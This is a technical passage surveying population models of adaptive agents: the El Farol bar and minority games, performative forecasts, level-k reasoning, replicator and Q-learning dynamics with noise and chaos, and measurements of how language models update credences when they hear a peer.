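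In Arthur's simulations, each agent received a random set of such rules, such as 6, 12 or 23, and always used the one that had been most accurate so far. Average attendance settled at 60. Agents kept changing rules, but on average 40% of the rules in use forecast more than 60 people and 60% forecast fewer. Arthur reasoned that if 70% of the rules in use forecast more than 60 people for a long time, only about 30 people would come. Rules that forecast about 30 would then be the most accurate, and agents would switch to them. Attendance does not settle at 60 if every available rule forecasts fewer than 60, because everyone then always goes.

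Arthur did not prove the result. Zambrano (2004) later treated the bar problem as a game, calculated its equilibria, and analysed mathematically how the simulated agents made inferences.

Knowing that attendance averages 60 does not help anyone decide whether to go tonight. Even if each person went independently with 60% probability, attendance would have a standard deviation of about five, and about half of all evenings would be too crowded. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes attendance as staying near the threshold but fluctuating significantly. A useful population model would have to predict both the average and these fluctuations.

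### The minority game

Physicists have analysed in detail a simpler version of the bar problem called the minority game. An odd number N of agents each choose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win. Everyone sees which side won in each of the last m rounds, so there are 2^m possible histories. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every history. Increasing m from 2 to 5 raises the number of histories from 4 to 32 and the number of strategies from 16 to about 4.3 billion.

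Each agent draws a few strategies at random, typically two, and keeps them for the whole game. After every round it gives a point to each of its strategies that would have chosen the winning side, whether or not it used that strategy. In the next round it plays the strategy with the most points.

Let σ² be the variance of the difference in numbers between the two sides. If all agents tossed coins, σ² would equal N. *The Minority Game*, an introductory guide, reports that for a given number of strategies per agent, σ²/N depends only on the ratio

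2^m/N.

With 101 agents, the results for three memory lengths are roughly as follows:

| Memory m | Ratio 2^m/N | Fluctuations compared with coin tossing | Does the history help to predict the winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | Much larger | No |
| 5 | 0.32 | Near their smallest | Hardly |
| 10 | 10 | Nearly equal | Yes |

*Self-organization, resources and strategies in a minority game* describes simulations in which the fluctuations match those of coin tossing at a ratio of about 0.2 and the critical ratio is about 0.34. The introductory guide puts the minimum of the fluctuations nearer to 0.5. *Minority Games* (2008) gives the critical ratio as 0.3374. Above it, the recent history makes one side more likely to win. Below it, both sides are equally likely to win after any history, although the margins can be very large.

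Below the critical ratio, σ is also proportional to N. If m stays the same and the group becomes ten times as large, the swings also become ten times as large and still involve the same fraction of the group. If the agents were independent coin tossers, the swings would become only about three times as large. The relative scatter doesn't fall as 1/√N because all agents see the same history. When there are few histories, many agents hold similar strategies and switch to a successful one together, which puts them in the majority.

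A model with a single average agent reproduces none of this. Averaged over the random draw, a strategy chooses each side half the time after every history, so the average agent picks either side with equal probability. The model therefore predicts that σ²/N is 1 at every ratio.

Theories that keep each agent's strategies fixed do much better. For any given history, about half the agents have two strategies that agree, which leaves them no choice. These forced choices typically put one side ahead by about √(N/2) agents, or seven when N is 101. Agents whose strategies disagree can offset this lead, but an agent's preference for one strategy affects its choices after many histories at once. If there are too many histories for the number of agents, these agents cannot offset every lead, and the leads that remain make the winner partly predictable.

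*Physics and Complexity* (2012) describes the strategies as quenched disorder, meaning differences that are random but fixed. Physicists developed methods for handling such disorder when studying spin glasses, which are magnets with irregular interactions between their atoms. *Replica symmetry breaking in the minority game* uses these methods to obtain a critical ratio of 0.3374, close to the value in simulations. The calculation uses the probabilities with which agents draw strategies, so it needs no separate equation for each of the 4.3 billion strategies. Below the critical ratio, the outcome also depends on how many points each strategy starts with.

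### Can a published forecast come true?

Agents can react to a population model itself. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because people who believe a published forecast change their plans, and a corrected forecast would make them change their plans again.

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a separate paper on election forecasts, replied that a forecaster can take the reaction into account. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a simple version of their argument. Let R(F) be the outcome if the forecast is F, with both numbers between 0 and 1. A published forecast comes true if

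F = R(F).

A forecast x is called a fixed point if the outcome it produces, R(x), equals x. R(0) cannot be below 0 and R(1) cannot be above 1, so if R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, its graph must meet the line on which outcome and forecast are equal.

Arthur's bar has no such forecast, because attendance jumps from 100 to 0 as the forecast reaches 60. But suppose that people differ in how much crowding they tolerate, with limits spread evenly from 40 to 80, and that each goes if the forecast is below their limit. For forecasts between 40 and 80, attendance is

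R(F) = 2.5(80 − F).

A forecast of 57 is now accurate to within one person. The regress Morgenstern worried about does not prevent this, because the forecaster can solve the equation before publishing the forecast.

The proof depends on continuity, and critics have doubted that people's reactions are continuous. In a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education*, the cosmologist John Barrow objected that the theorem Simon used cannot be applied to discrete choices. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Henshel's view that the continuity condition rarely holds in society. Barrow's objection is correct for exact forecasts of head counts, but how much it matters in practice depends on the size of the jumps in R. If the largest jump is one person, some forecast is right to within one person, but in Arthur's original problem the jump is 100 people.

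The forecaster also has to know R, including how many people believe the forecast. If half of the people with different limits ignore it and always go, the correct forecast rises from 57 to about 67, and 79 people would arrive if the forecaster still published 57. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, calls these information requirements stringent and notes that forecasters may never find a correct forecast even when one exists. He also describes a 1964 result by Rothschild for a market in which suppliers respond to price forecasts. The price settles if the forecast is perfect and the market is stable, but never reaches equilibrium if the forecast is slightly wrong.

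Correcting the forecast by trial and error can make it worse. If a forecaster predicts that 58 people will come to the bar, 55 come. Predicting 55 the next week brings 62 or 63, and predicting that number brings about 44. Soon the bar alternates between full and empty. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a general condition for repeated refitting to converge. When the forecast is a single number fitted by squared error, the outcome must change by less than the forecast does. Here it changes 2.5 times as much. Moving the forecast halfway towards each new result would work in this example, because each error would be three quarters the size of the previous one.

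Some groups have more than one correct forecast. Suppose a bank's customers withdraw their money if they believe a forecast that most others will. Either forecast would then be correct, that everybody will withdraw or that nobody will. Palacio-Vera calls agents that do what they expect others to do "trackers" and agents that do the opposite "hermits". In his model, a forecaster can be right about a group of trackers who believe the forecast, even if nobody could have predicted the group without publishing one. A forecaster's good record with such a group may therefore reflect influence rather than an accurate model.

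Palacio-Vera finds that, in groups with many hermits, a correct published forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how many people believe it. His agents revise their expectations after each error, whereas those in the 1954 argument have no chance to learn.

If forecasts only have to be right on average, people's reactions to them need not be continuous. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always efficiently find randomised forecasts that match outcomes on average, however people react. In Arthur's bar, a forecaster could publish a number just under 60 on 60% of evenings and one just over 60 on the rest. Average attendance would be 60, as forecast, but the bar would be either full or empty every night. Perdomo also shows that forecasts can pass demanding tests of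 this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

These results counter the claim that correct public forecasts are impossible in principle, but they do not show that a modeller can find a useful one. Keeping the forecast private would prevent agents from reacting to it, but the modeller would still have to predict agents that forecast one another.

### Stopping the sequence of beliefs

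In one closure, agents reason only a limited number of steps ahead. The usual test is a guessing game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is the player closest to two thirds of the average. Level-0 players choose at random and average 50. Level-1 players assume everyone else is at level 0 and choose 33, level-2 players assume everyone else is at level 1 and choose 22, and level-k players choose 50 × (2/3)^k. With unlimited reasoning, everyone would choose 0.

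*Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) gives the formulas for a population with a mixture of levels. If the levels follow a Poisson distribution with average τ, the average guess is

Σ f(k) × 50 × (2/3)^k = 50e^(−τ/3),

where f(k) is the fraction of players at level k. For τ = 1.5 this is 30. In the cognitive-hierarchy version, each player responds to the actual mixture of levels below its own, and the average is 33 or 34. Either way, the modeller needs only the behaviour at level 0 and the distribution of levels.

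In Arthur's bar, the result is much more sensitive to the distribution of reasoning levels. Level-0 agents toss a coin, so level-1 agents expect 50 people and go. Level-2 agents expect a full bar and stay at home, while level-3 agents expect an empty one and go. With the same Poisson distribution, about 59 people go, but the bar is full if everyone is at level 1 and empty if everyone is at level 2. Deeper reasoning does not help if all the agents reason to the same depth, as copies of one language model might.

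Fictitious play avoids beliefs about beliefs altogether. Each agent counts its opponents' past actions, assumes that the proportions will stay the same, and chooses the best reply. Perepelitsa (2019), in *Learning by Fictitious Play in Large Populations*, derived an equation for how such beliefs spread across a population whose members meet in random pairs. Let f(x₁, x₂, t) be the density of agents that have counted x₁ plays of action 1 and x₂ plays of action 2. Then

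∂f/∂t + ∂(u₁f)/∂x₁ + ∂(u₂f)/∂x₂ = 0, with u_i = B_i − μx_i.

Here B_i is the fraction of agents whose best reply is currently action i, and μ is the rate of forgetting. In the equation, each agent's count for an action changes at the rate at which the agent meets that action.

Perepelitsa tested the equation on a game that pays both players 1 if they choose different actions and nothing if they choose the same one. Two players who start with the same beliefs can choose the same action in every round and never earn anything. The 1,000 simulated agents started with different counts, all of which favoured action 2, so at first everyone played action 1 and earned nothing. As the counts evened out, differences between agents began to matter, and the population approached an even split in which about half of the meetings paid. The simulated distribution of counts agreed well with the equation.

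If all agents have nearly the same beliefs, the equation reduces to one for the average belief Λ,

dΛ/dt = [B(Λ) − Λ]/(x₁ + x₂),

which is a form of best-response dynamics. Forgetting pulls beliefs together and makes this approximation better. But the derivation treats the beliefs of any two agents as independent. That is reasonable for private meetings in a large population, but not for a bar whose attendance everyone sees.

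Mean-field games instead assume that every agent correctly foresees the population average. Stella and Bauso (2018), in *Mean-field Games for Bio-inspired Collective Decision-making in Dynamical Networks*, apply them to a population with the three states of the honeybee model. Each agent chooses its transition rates to minimise a cost that depends on how fast it switches and how many others share its state. A rate equation runs forward from the initial head counts, while a second equation runs backward from the end of the period to find each agent's best rates. The solution is a fixed point over the whole path, where the agents' best rates produce the head counts they expected. This ends the sequence of beliefs about one another, but a group has no reason to follow the path if its members cannot work it out or expect different paths.

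### How far ahead do language models reason?

A modeller who uses a limited-depth closure for language models has to know their levels, and a guess in one game is weak evidence of them. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) ran 25 rounds of a guessing game with each model and compared the results with those of 132 students and 130 professionals. The rules were reworded to make the models less likely to rely on analyses of the game in their training data. But the game had only two players, so the lower number always won. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) points out that zero is then at least as good as any other guess, whatever the opponent does, which is not guaranteed with more players. A model that answers zero in the two-player game may therefore have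 reached that answer without considering its opponent.

The game also limits how deep a level of reasoning a test can detect. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) notes that many standard games cannot identify reasoning beyond a certain level, and designs games that can. In the guessing game, levels 10 and 11 would choose 0.87 and 0.58, which both round to 1, and the choices of all higher levels round to 0. *CHBench* (2025) fits only levels 0 to 3, so it cannot assign a model a higher level.

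A correctly measured reasoning level may not apply to another game. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) proposes that a language model recalls a level suited to the type of game and keeps it when the game is repeated. Constant levels would suit a population model, but a level measured in the guessing game might be wrong for the bar problem. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) argues that earlier tests show whether language models behave strategically, but not how. A language model that extends a trend in past guesses could look like one that reasons about other players, yet respond differently when the rules change.

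Researchers have also put language models in versions of the bar problem. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), agents could move around and talk to each other. According to *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), the 20 agents in that study formed social groups, and attendance fluctuated slightly above the bar's capacity. Arthur's simple rules also produced average attendance near capacity, so such an average does not show how deeply the agents reasoned.

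The prompt can affect agents' choices as much as the depth of their reasoning does. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), agents earn 10 points at an uncrowded bar, lose 2 at a crowded one and earn 1 for staying home. An agent that maximises its expected points should go unless it puts the chance of a crowd above 75%. Every agent's prompt includes the advice that going is usually the better choice. If they all follow it, the bar is overcrowded every time. An experimenter could give some agents different advice to find out how much of the crowding comes from the shared prompt.

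## Equations for populations that learn by reinforcement

Many agents adapt to one another by reinforcement learning, without forecasting anything. They try actions, keep a running score of the rewards and choose the better-scoring actions more often. Rate equations with fixed rates can't describe such agents, but a modeller who knows how they keep score can write equations for how rewards change their policies, which are the probabilities with which they choose each action.

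### From rewards to a replicator equation

Sato, Akiyama and Crutchfield, in *Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation*, derive such equations from the learning rule of a single agent. The agent keeps a score Q_i for each action i and acts many times before its policy changes noticeably. If R_i is the average reward from action i during that time, the score follows

dQ_i/dt = R_i − αQ_i,

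where α is the rate of forgetting. This is the exponentially fading memory described earlier, and with α = 0 the agent never forgets.

The agent then turns its scores into probabilities:

x_i = e^(βQ_i) / Σ_k e^(βQ_k).

The language models' word probabilities followed the same formula, with 1/T in place of β, so a higher β makes the agent's choices less random. Differentiating the formula gives

dx_i/dt = βx_i (dQ_i/dt − Σ_k x_k dQ_k/dt),

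so an action becomes more likely if its score rises faster than average. The last step is to insert the equation for the scores. This leaves Q_i on the right-hand side, but βQ_i equals ln x_i plus a constant that is the same for every action and cancels. The result contains only probabilities and rewards:

dx_i/dt = βx_i (R_i − R̄) − αx_i (ln x_i − Σ_k x_k ln x_k),

where R̄ is the agent's average reward over all its actions.

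The term with β is the replicator equation, which biologists use for populations in which each type spreads in proportion to its advantage over the average. Jung and colleagues' equation for agents that copy each other has a term of the same form, but here the x_i describe the habits of one agent. The term with α represents forgetting, which makes rare actions more likely and common ones less likely.

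With two actions and a constant difference ΔR between their rewards, an agent that never forgets follows

dx/dt = βΔR x(1 − x).

This is the recruitment equation with s = βΔR, so a single learner can follow the same S-shaped curve as a group of fixed-rule agents. Forgetting prevents the learner from settling entirely on the better action, and the odds of choosing it level off at e^(βΔR/α). For ΔR = 1, β = 0.2 and α = 0.1, the learner ends up choosing the better action 88% of the time.

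When two agents learn from each other, the rewards are no longer constant. If a_ij is the reward for playing action i against action j, and the other agent plays j with probability y_j, then the expected reward for action i is R_i = Σ_j a_ij y_j. Each agent's replicator equation therefore contains the other agent's policy. Sato and colleagues assume that policies change slowly compared with the agents' actions and that the agents choose independently. Because they don't assume that one agent learns much faster than the other, the modeller has to solve the two equations together.

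### Averaging over infinitely many interactions

Standard learning programs also have to value actions that pay off later. In temporal-difference learning, an agent keeps an estimate for each action in each state of its environment. After acting, it calculates

error = (1 − γ)r + γ × (value of the next state) − (old estimate),

where r is the reward and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the future. It then changes the estimate by a fraction η of the error, the learning rate. In Q-learning, the value of the next state is the highest estimate among its actions. In a variant called SARSA, it is the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next. Actor-critic learners keep separate estimates of how good each state is.

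The temporal-difference error is random because it depends on what the other agents happened to do and which state followed. Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2019), in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, remove this randomness by having each agent collect a batch of B interactions before it updates, then taking B to infinity. The average error then depends only on the agents' current policies and the environment's transition probabilities, which the modeller can write into an equation.

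The simplest case has one environmental state and γ = 0. Each estimate moves a fraction η towards the action's average reward, and the new policy is

x_i(new) = x_i^(1−η) e^(ηβR_i) / Σ_k x_k^(1−η) e^(ηβR_k).

The exponent 1 − η has the same effect as forgetting because each new estimate partly replaces the old one. Barfuss and colleagues found that such equations can settle, cycle or behave chaotically with two agents, two actions and two environmental states.

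An infinite batch also contains every action that an agent ever chooses. In a batch of B interactions, an action chosen with probability x is missing with probability (1 − x)^B. An agent that takes an action 2% of the time therefore updates that action's value after 87% of batches of 100 interactions, but after only 2% of interactions if it learns from each one separately.

The outcome can change completely when learners rarely try one of their actions. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses two Q-learners that update after every interaction. An agent that cooperates loses 1 point and the other agent gains 2, so defecting always earns more, and the replicator equation without forgetting predicts that defection takes over. The learners make a fixed fraction of their choices at random and otherwise choose the action with the higher estimated value.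 If that fraction is below 29% and both start with the same sufficiently optimistic estimates, they end up favouring cooperation most of the time. When 1% of choices are random, they favour it more than 99% of the time.

This happens because the learners' estimate of the value of defecting falls quickly and recovers slowly. When it exceeds their estimate for cooperating, both defect, earn little and soon lower it. They then return to cooperating and try defection so rarely that its estimate takes a long time to rise again. Geng and colleagues do not consider this a sound basis for cooperation, because it disappears if the learners explore more.

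The size of each update matters too, even with infinite batches. In rock-paper-scissors without forgetting, the differential equation for two players with the same starting policy circles the even mixture at a constant distance. Galla (2009), in *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning*, shows that players who update in finite steps spiral outwards instead, until they use one action almost exclusively for long periods. The even mixture becomes stable only if

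α > 1 − √(1 − β²/3),

where α is the fraction of each score forgotten per update. For β = 0.1 this is about 0.0017.

### Why a large population needs a distribution

Sato and colleagues' equations don't simplify large groups, because a thousand agents with two actions each need a thousand equations. *Modelling the Dynamics of Multiagent Q-Learning in Repeated Symmetric Games* (Hu, Leung and Leung, 2019) replaces these with one equation for the distribution of the agents' estimates. In its model, each agent plays a two-player game with several randomly chosen opponents at each step. The mean-field approximation replaces these opponents with a single imaginary opponent that follows the population's average policy x̄.

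An agent with estimates Q then changes its estimate for action j at the average rate

v_j = ηx_j(Q)[R_j(x̄) − Q_j].

The factor x_j(Q) appears because the agent learns about an action only when it takes it. If p(Q, t) is the density of agents with estimates Q, then

∂p/∂t = −Σ_j ∂(p v_j)/∂Q_j.

This equation describes agents moving through the space of possible estimates, with none created or removed. The average policy x̄ is x(Q) averaged over this density.

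One reason an equation for the average estimate alone would fail is that the average policy is not the policy of an agent with average estimates. Suppose that β = 2. If every agent values A one point above B, 88% of choices are A. If half the agents value A two points above B and the rest value both equally, the average difference is still one point, but only 74% of choices are A.

The agents also learn at different speeds. An agent that values A two points below B takes A only 1.8% of the time, so it updates its estimate of A about one twenty-eighth as often as an agent with no preference. If A becomes the better action, the agents that prefer B most strongly are the slowest to learn this, and an average over the population doesn't show how many of them there are.

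The distribution matters most while the population is changing. If the average policy settles, every agent's estimate for an action approaches the same average reward, and the distribution shrinks towards a point. But when several outcomes are possible, the initial distribution can determine which one the population reaches.

Hu and colleagues compared the equation with simulations of individual agents, using several types of game and different initial estimates, and report that it describes the qualitatively different patterns well. The evidence was fairly thin, and one reviewer said the experimental section was not strong, in the reviews that NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper. In *The Dynamics of Q-learning in Population Games*, Hu, Leung and colleagues (2022) report that a successor model was accurate in all the settings they tested. Wang, Mu and colleagues extend the approach beyond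 Q-learning in *Modelling the Dynamics of Regret Minimization in Large Agent Populations*, deriving a similar model for agents that try to minimise their regret at not having chosen differently.

The 2019 equation leaves out the randomness of individual experience. In the equation, agents that start with identical estimates keep identical estimates, but real learners' estimates diverge because they meet different opponents. In a steady population with learning rate η, the standard deviation of an estimate is about √(η/(2 − η)) times that of a single reward, or 23% for η = 0.1. A smaller learning rate or more opponents per step reduces this scatter.

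The grid needed to represent the density on a computer grows exponentially with the number of actions. At 20 cells per action, the grid has 400 cells for two actions and about 10 trillion for ten.

### Learners on a network with a shared resource

Wang, Hua and Liu (2026), in *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback*, extend the method to agents on a fixed network. Cooperation restores a shared resource, defection depletes it, and the resource level changes the rewards for both actions. The model combines an equation for the distribution of estimates with one for the resource.

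Wang and colleagues close their equations by dropping several correlations. They assume that an agent's neighbours choose independently of each other and that each follows the population's average policy, so the equations can't represent clusters of cooperators or differences in behaviour between well-connected and poorly connected agents. They also assume that every agent updates an action at the population's average rate of choosing it. This removes the link between an agent's own estimates and its speed of learning, which Hu and colleagues' equation includes. Wang and colleagues also ignore random scatter in individual updates.

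Even so, the predictions were close to simulations on four types of network. The typical error in the cooperation rate and in the resource, both measured from 0 to 1, was on the order of 0.01, and it generally fell as the team added agents or links. The predictions deviated most visibly when agents were linked to others nearby in space, where local correlations are strongest.

These tests used an easier case, in which a healthy resource made defection more attractive, so different starting points led to similar final levels and early errors tended to disappear. The team also studied the opposite case, in which a healthy resource favours cooperation. When the resource changed slowly, the agents had time to learn to cooperate and it recovered. When it changed faster, it collapsed before they could learn, and cooperation stayed low. The team calculated these outcomes from the equations alone.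 Near the boundary between recovery and collapse, even an error of 0.01 could lead to the wrong prediction.

### Small batches keep cycles going

Galla studied two players who update after a finite batch of interactions, as real learners must. Each player calculates the average payoff every action would have earned against the opponent's last B moves, adds it to that action's score and adjusts its policy. The sampling adds noise to each update, with a standard deviation proportional to 1/√B.

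In a Prisoner's Dilemma, this noise does little harm to the equation's accuracy. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If α = β, the replicator equation with forgetting predicts that each player defects 77% of the time. Halving α raises the predicted rate to 90%. Individual runs with batches of 10 fluctuated around the prediction, and the average of 1,000 runs matched it.

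In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, a disturbance makes the policies rotate. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the noise-free players spiral in towards using each action a third of the time. One rotation takes about 108 updates, and the distance from the even mixture shrinks by a factor of e in about 120. New sampling errors arrive long before the old ones die away, so the players keep cycling. Galla's method can also give the size of the cycles. For these values, the standard deviation of the probability of playing rock is about 7 percentage points with batches of 10 and 2 points with batches of 100.

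Averaging over many runs would hide these cycles, because they peak at different times in different runs. An experimenter could test whether noise sustains a cycle by quadrupling the batch size. If it does, the cycle's amplitude should fall by about half, but a cycle that the deterministic equation predicts should hardly change.

Noise can also change average rewards. Sanders, Galla and Shapiro (2011), in *Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics*, studied players whose policies are pulled towards their own past averages, which helps learning converge. In matching pennies, one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both play heads half the time and neither gains on average. Sampling noise kept the policies cycling around this point, and if the players had different learning parameters, one could win more than it lost. The average reward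 depends on the product of the two players' deviations from one half, and this product need not average zero even if each deviation does.

These results are for two players. In a large population, sampling errors mostly cancel if agents observe different opponents, but not if everyone learns from the same events, as in the minority game.

### Large batches make switching rare

In some games, noise determines which equilibrium learners reach. Geng and colleagues used a Stag Hunt, in which two agents earn 4 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. An agent that cooperates alone gets nothing, while its partner gets 2. Always cooperating and always defecting are both stable, so the deterministic equation predicts that agents which start by defecting will never stop. In simulations they eventually switched to cooperation, and switched sooner with smaller batches.

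Geng and colleagues derived the switching rates for a learner playing against itself. If it rarely explores but its batches are large enough to include some exploration, the rate of switching from defection to cooperation varies mainly as

exp[−B(P − S)²/(η(R − S)²)],

where R and P are the rewards for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and S is the reward for cooperating alone. For the payoffs above and η = 0.1, the exponent is −0.625B. Ten more interactions per batch therefore make the typical wait about 500 times as long. The exponent for switching back is −40B, so the learner spends nearly all its time cooperating if it can run long enough to escape defection at all.

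Quadrupling the batch size only halves the scatter around an equilibrium, but it can make a switch that happens regularly too rare to observe. An experimenter who estimated the switching time from the visible scatter could therefore be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

Network structure can unintentionally change batch size. In another of Geng and colleagues' experiments, agents with fewer connections reached cooperation sooner. They also collected fewer interactions between updates, and the team argues that the extra noise helped them escape defection. Giving every agent the same number of interactions per update would test this explanation.

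### Learning that never settles

Equations without noise can still produce irregular behaviour. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, randomly generated two-player games with 50 actions per player. The players followed the scoring rule with forgetting and knew each other's exact policies, as if their batches were infinite.

Some pairs settled on fixed policies. Others cycled through policies or behaved chaotically, meaning that tiny differences in their starting policies grew exponentially. In the most irregular cases, the probability of an action could be very high for a short time and then fall as low as 10^(−72).

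Learning usually settled if one player's gain was close to the other's loss and both forgot quickly, but usually failed to settle if their payoffs were unrelated and their memories were long. For a given relation between payoffs, whether learning settles depends mainly on the ratio α/β. Forgetting, set by α, moves players back towards random choice, while a high β makes each respond strongly to the other's latest change, so a low ratio favours instability. Parameters fitted to human players suggest that people may learn in or near the chaotic region, but most of those experiments used games with few actions.

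*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) extends the analysis beyond two players and reports that learning is less likely to settle on a single outcome as the number of players grows. In competitive games, the players' strategies cycle or change chaotically, whereas in cooperative games they can settle on many different outcomes, depending on where they start.

This result is more relevant to groups whose members have different roles and particular partners, and it doesn't imply that a large swarm of learners will be chaotic. In the random games, a player's reward depends on exactly which action each of the others takes, and every combination has its own random payoff. If the population is well mixed and interactions are anonymous, a player's reward depends only on the average policy, which becomes steadier as agents are added.

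### What chaos leaves predictable

Chaos limits how far ahead a modeller can predict individual policies. Suppose small errors double every 20 updates and the modeller knows the policies to within 0.1 percentage points. The error would then reach 10 points after about 130 updates. Measuring the policies a thousand times as accurately would extend the forecast by only 200 updates.

Long-run averages can remain predictable. Sato and colleagues report chaos in rock-paper-scissors between two agents that never forget, when one agent's gain is the other's loss. For such agents, the replicator equation gives

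d ln(x_i/x_k)/dt = β(R_i − R_k).

If both agents start with every action in use, a conserved quantity keeps all probabilities away from zero, so ln(x_i/x_k) stays bounded. Its average rate of change over a long run must therefore be zero, so all three actions must earn the same on average. In this game, that requires the opponent to play each action a third of the time on average, even though either agent may strongly favour rock at any moment. The modeller can derive this without solving the equation. The argument requires very small updates, because larger ones drive the policies outwards.

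With forgetting, the modeller usually has to find the averages by running the equations for a long time. These runs can also show the range of each probability and how often large swings occur. Galla and Farmer found that changes in the players' total reward came in bursts separated by quiet periods, as price changes do in financial markets. A model could predict how common such bursts are, but could not predict long in advance when the next one would begin.

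A group's strategies can also keep changing while the quantity of interest stays nearly constant. In one of Geng and colleagues' simulations, agents learned to choose among 100 strategies for a repeated game. They eventually cycled endlessly between unconditional cooperation and two strategies that respond to the partner's last move, but the cooperation rate stayed close to 100%, so someone who needed only that rate could ignore the cycle.

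Averages are less reliable if the group has several possible long-run behaviours, because a run from one starting point shows only one of them. Galla and Farmer also saw policies fluctuate for a long time and then suddenly settle. An average taken before they settled could not be used to predict the change.

### The agents these equations describe

These equations all describe agents that keep a small table of scores or probabilities and update it by a known rule. Hu and colleagues' agents have one estimate per action, and Barfuss and colleagues' examples have only two actions in each of two states. The table grows quickly as agents observe more. An agent that observes ten yes-or-no facts and has four actions needs 4,096 estimates, far too many for an equation that describes their distribution across a population.

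When a learner stores its values in a table, a reward for one action in one situation directly changes only that entry. A large neural network uses the same weights in many situations, so training it in one can change what it does in others. Its policy after an update depends on all its weights, not just its current probabilities in the game. Many training programs also reuse old experience or average past updates, which adds hidden variables. The replicator equation may still describe such a network when it repeatedly chooses between a few options, but a modeller can't assume this just because the network is trained with rewards.

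No evidence shows that language models that learn in context keep a score for each action or forget at a constant rate. They can also learn at every exchange, whereas Sato and colleagues' derivation requires policies to stay nearly constant over many exchanges. A modeller therefore has to infer these agents' updating rule from their behaviour before writing an equation for the group.

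## Measuring the agents' rules and fitting the group's equations from data

A modeller can build a population model from measurements in three ways: test one agent in many situations and use its responses to simulate a group, fit an equation to recordings of whole groups, or run a detailed simulation in short bursts and skip the time in between. Each method assumes that what the modeller measured stays the same throughout the forecast.

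### Probing one agent

Suppose each agent's opinion is a number and the agent hears one other agent at a time. The modeller chooses a grid of pairs (x, y), where x is the agent's present opinion and y is the opinion it hears, and records the agent's new opinion for each pair in a table. Interpolating between the grid points gives a function f(x, y) that a computer can apply millions of times without running the language model again. The modeller uses this function to simulate a large population and runs a few small groups of real agents as a check. Flint and colleagues' table for 1,365 memory states was a measurement of the same kind.

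The method fails if the grid leaves out something that affects the answer, such as the wording of a message or an earlier conversation. Small errors can also add up. If f is half a percentage point too high in every situation, the group's average can be 15 points too high after 30 rounds. If the group corrects a tenth of any deviation in each round, the error levels off at 5 points.

### Language models that do not average

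Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, used probing to test the classical theory of consensus, in which each agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it sees. The theory assumes that an agent's new opinion lies between those it has seen, that exchanges leave the group's average opinion unchanged, and that the weight an agent gives a neighbour depends on the network, not the message.

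The opinions were credences, or stated probabilities that a claim is true. Of the 45 claims, 15 were true, 15 were common myths and 15 were unsettled. In each exchange, the chat history showed the model giving one of seven credences between 5% and 95%. A message then reported another participant's credence in neutral, assertive, hesitant or wordy language. In control exchanges, a request to reconsider replaced this message. Each of the eight models completed 9,135 exchanges, for a total of 73,080. Dhayalkar calculated each answer from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible digits, which avoided the randomness of sampling.

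All three assumptions failed. The table shows how often a model's new credence lay outside the range between its old credence and its peer's, and how often it moved away from the peer's credence when the two started at least 30 points apart. Drift is the average change in the two participants' mean credence, in percentage points.

| Model | Outside the range | Away from the peer | Drift, true claims | Drift, false claims |
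|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 68% | 22% | +22.9 | +24.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% | 19% | +10.0 | +9.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22% | 8% | +0.3 | −7.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38% | 22% | +6.9 | −2.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34% | 13% | +10.2 | −1.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38% | 24% | +10.7 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 14% | +18.7 | −8.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 5% | +5.0 | −8.4 |

Averaging the two visible opinions would give zero in every column. The two smallest models' confidence rose by about the same amount whether a claim was true or false, so they were agreeing rather than weighing evidence.

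Dhayalkar describes movement away from a peer as repulsion, but a model's own belief could also cause it. Suppose an agent at 50% hears 20% from a peer, while its training inclines it towards 90%. If it gives these numbers weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, its new credence is 56%. It has moved away from the peer even though the peer's opinion pulled the average down. The models did change their answers in the control exchanges without a peer. A stricter count that allows for these changes still finds 4% to 38% of new credences outside the range, but Dhayalkar reports no such correction for movement away from peers. The results therefore rule out averaging of the visible opinions, but not averaging that also includes the model's own fixed opinion.

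Dhayalkar next ran 640 groups of 12 real agents for eight rounds each. The gap between the most extreme opinions widened in 6% to 26% of rounds, depending on the model, which cannot happen under averaging. Errors in predicting the next round were 1.3 to 4 times as large with classical averaging as with the measured function. This is a fair test of the function because Dhayalkar had measured it on single agents, not these groups. But the groups discussed four of the 45 claims used to measure the function, and the prompts had the same form.

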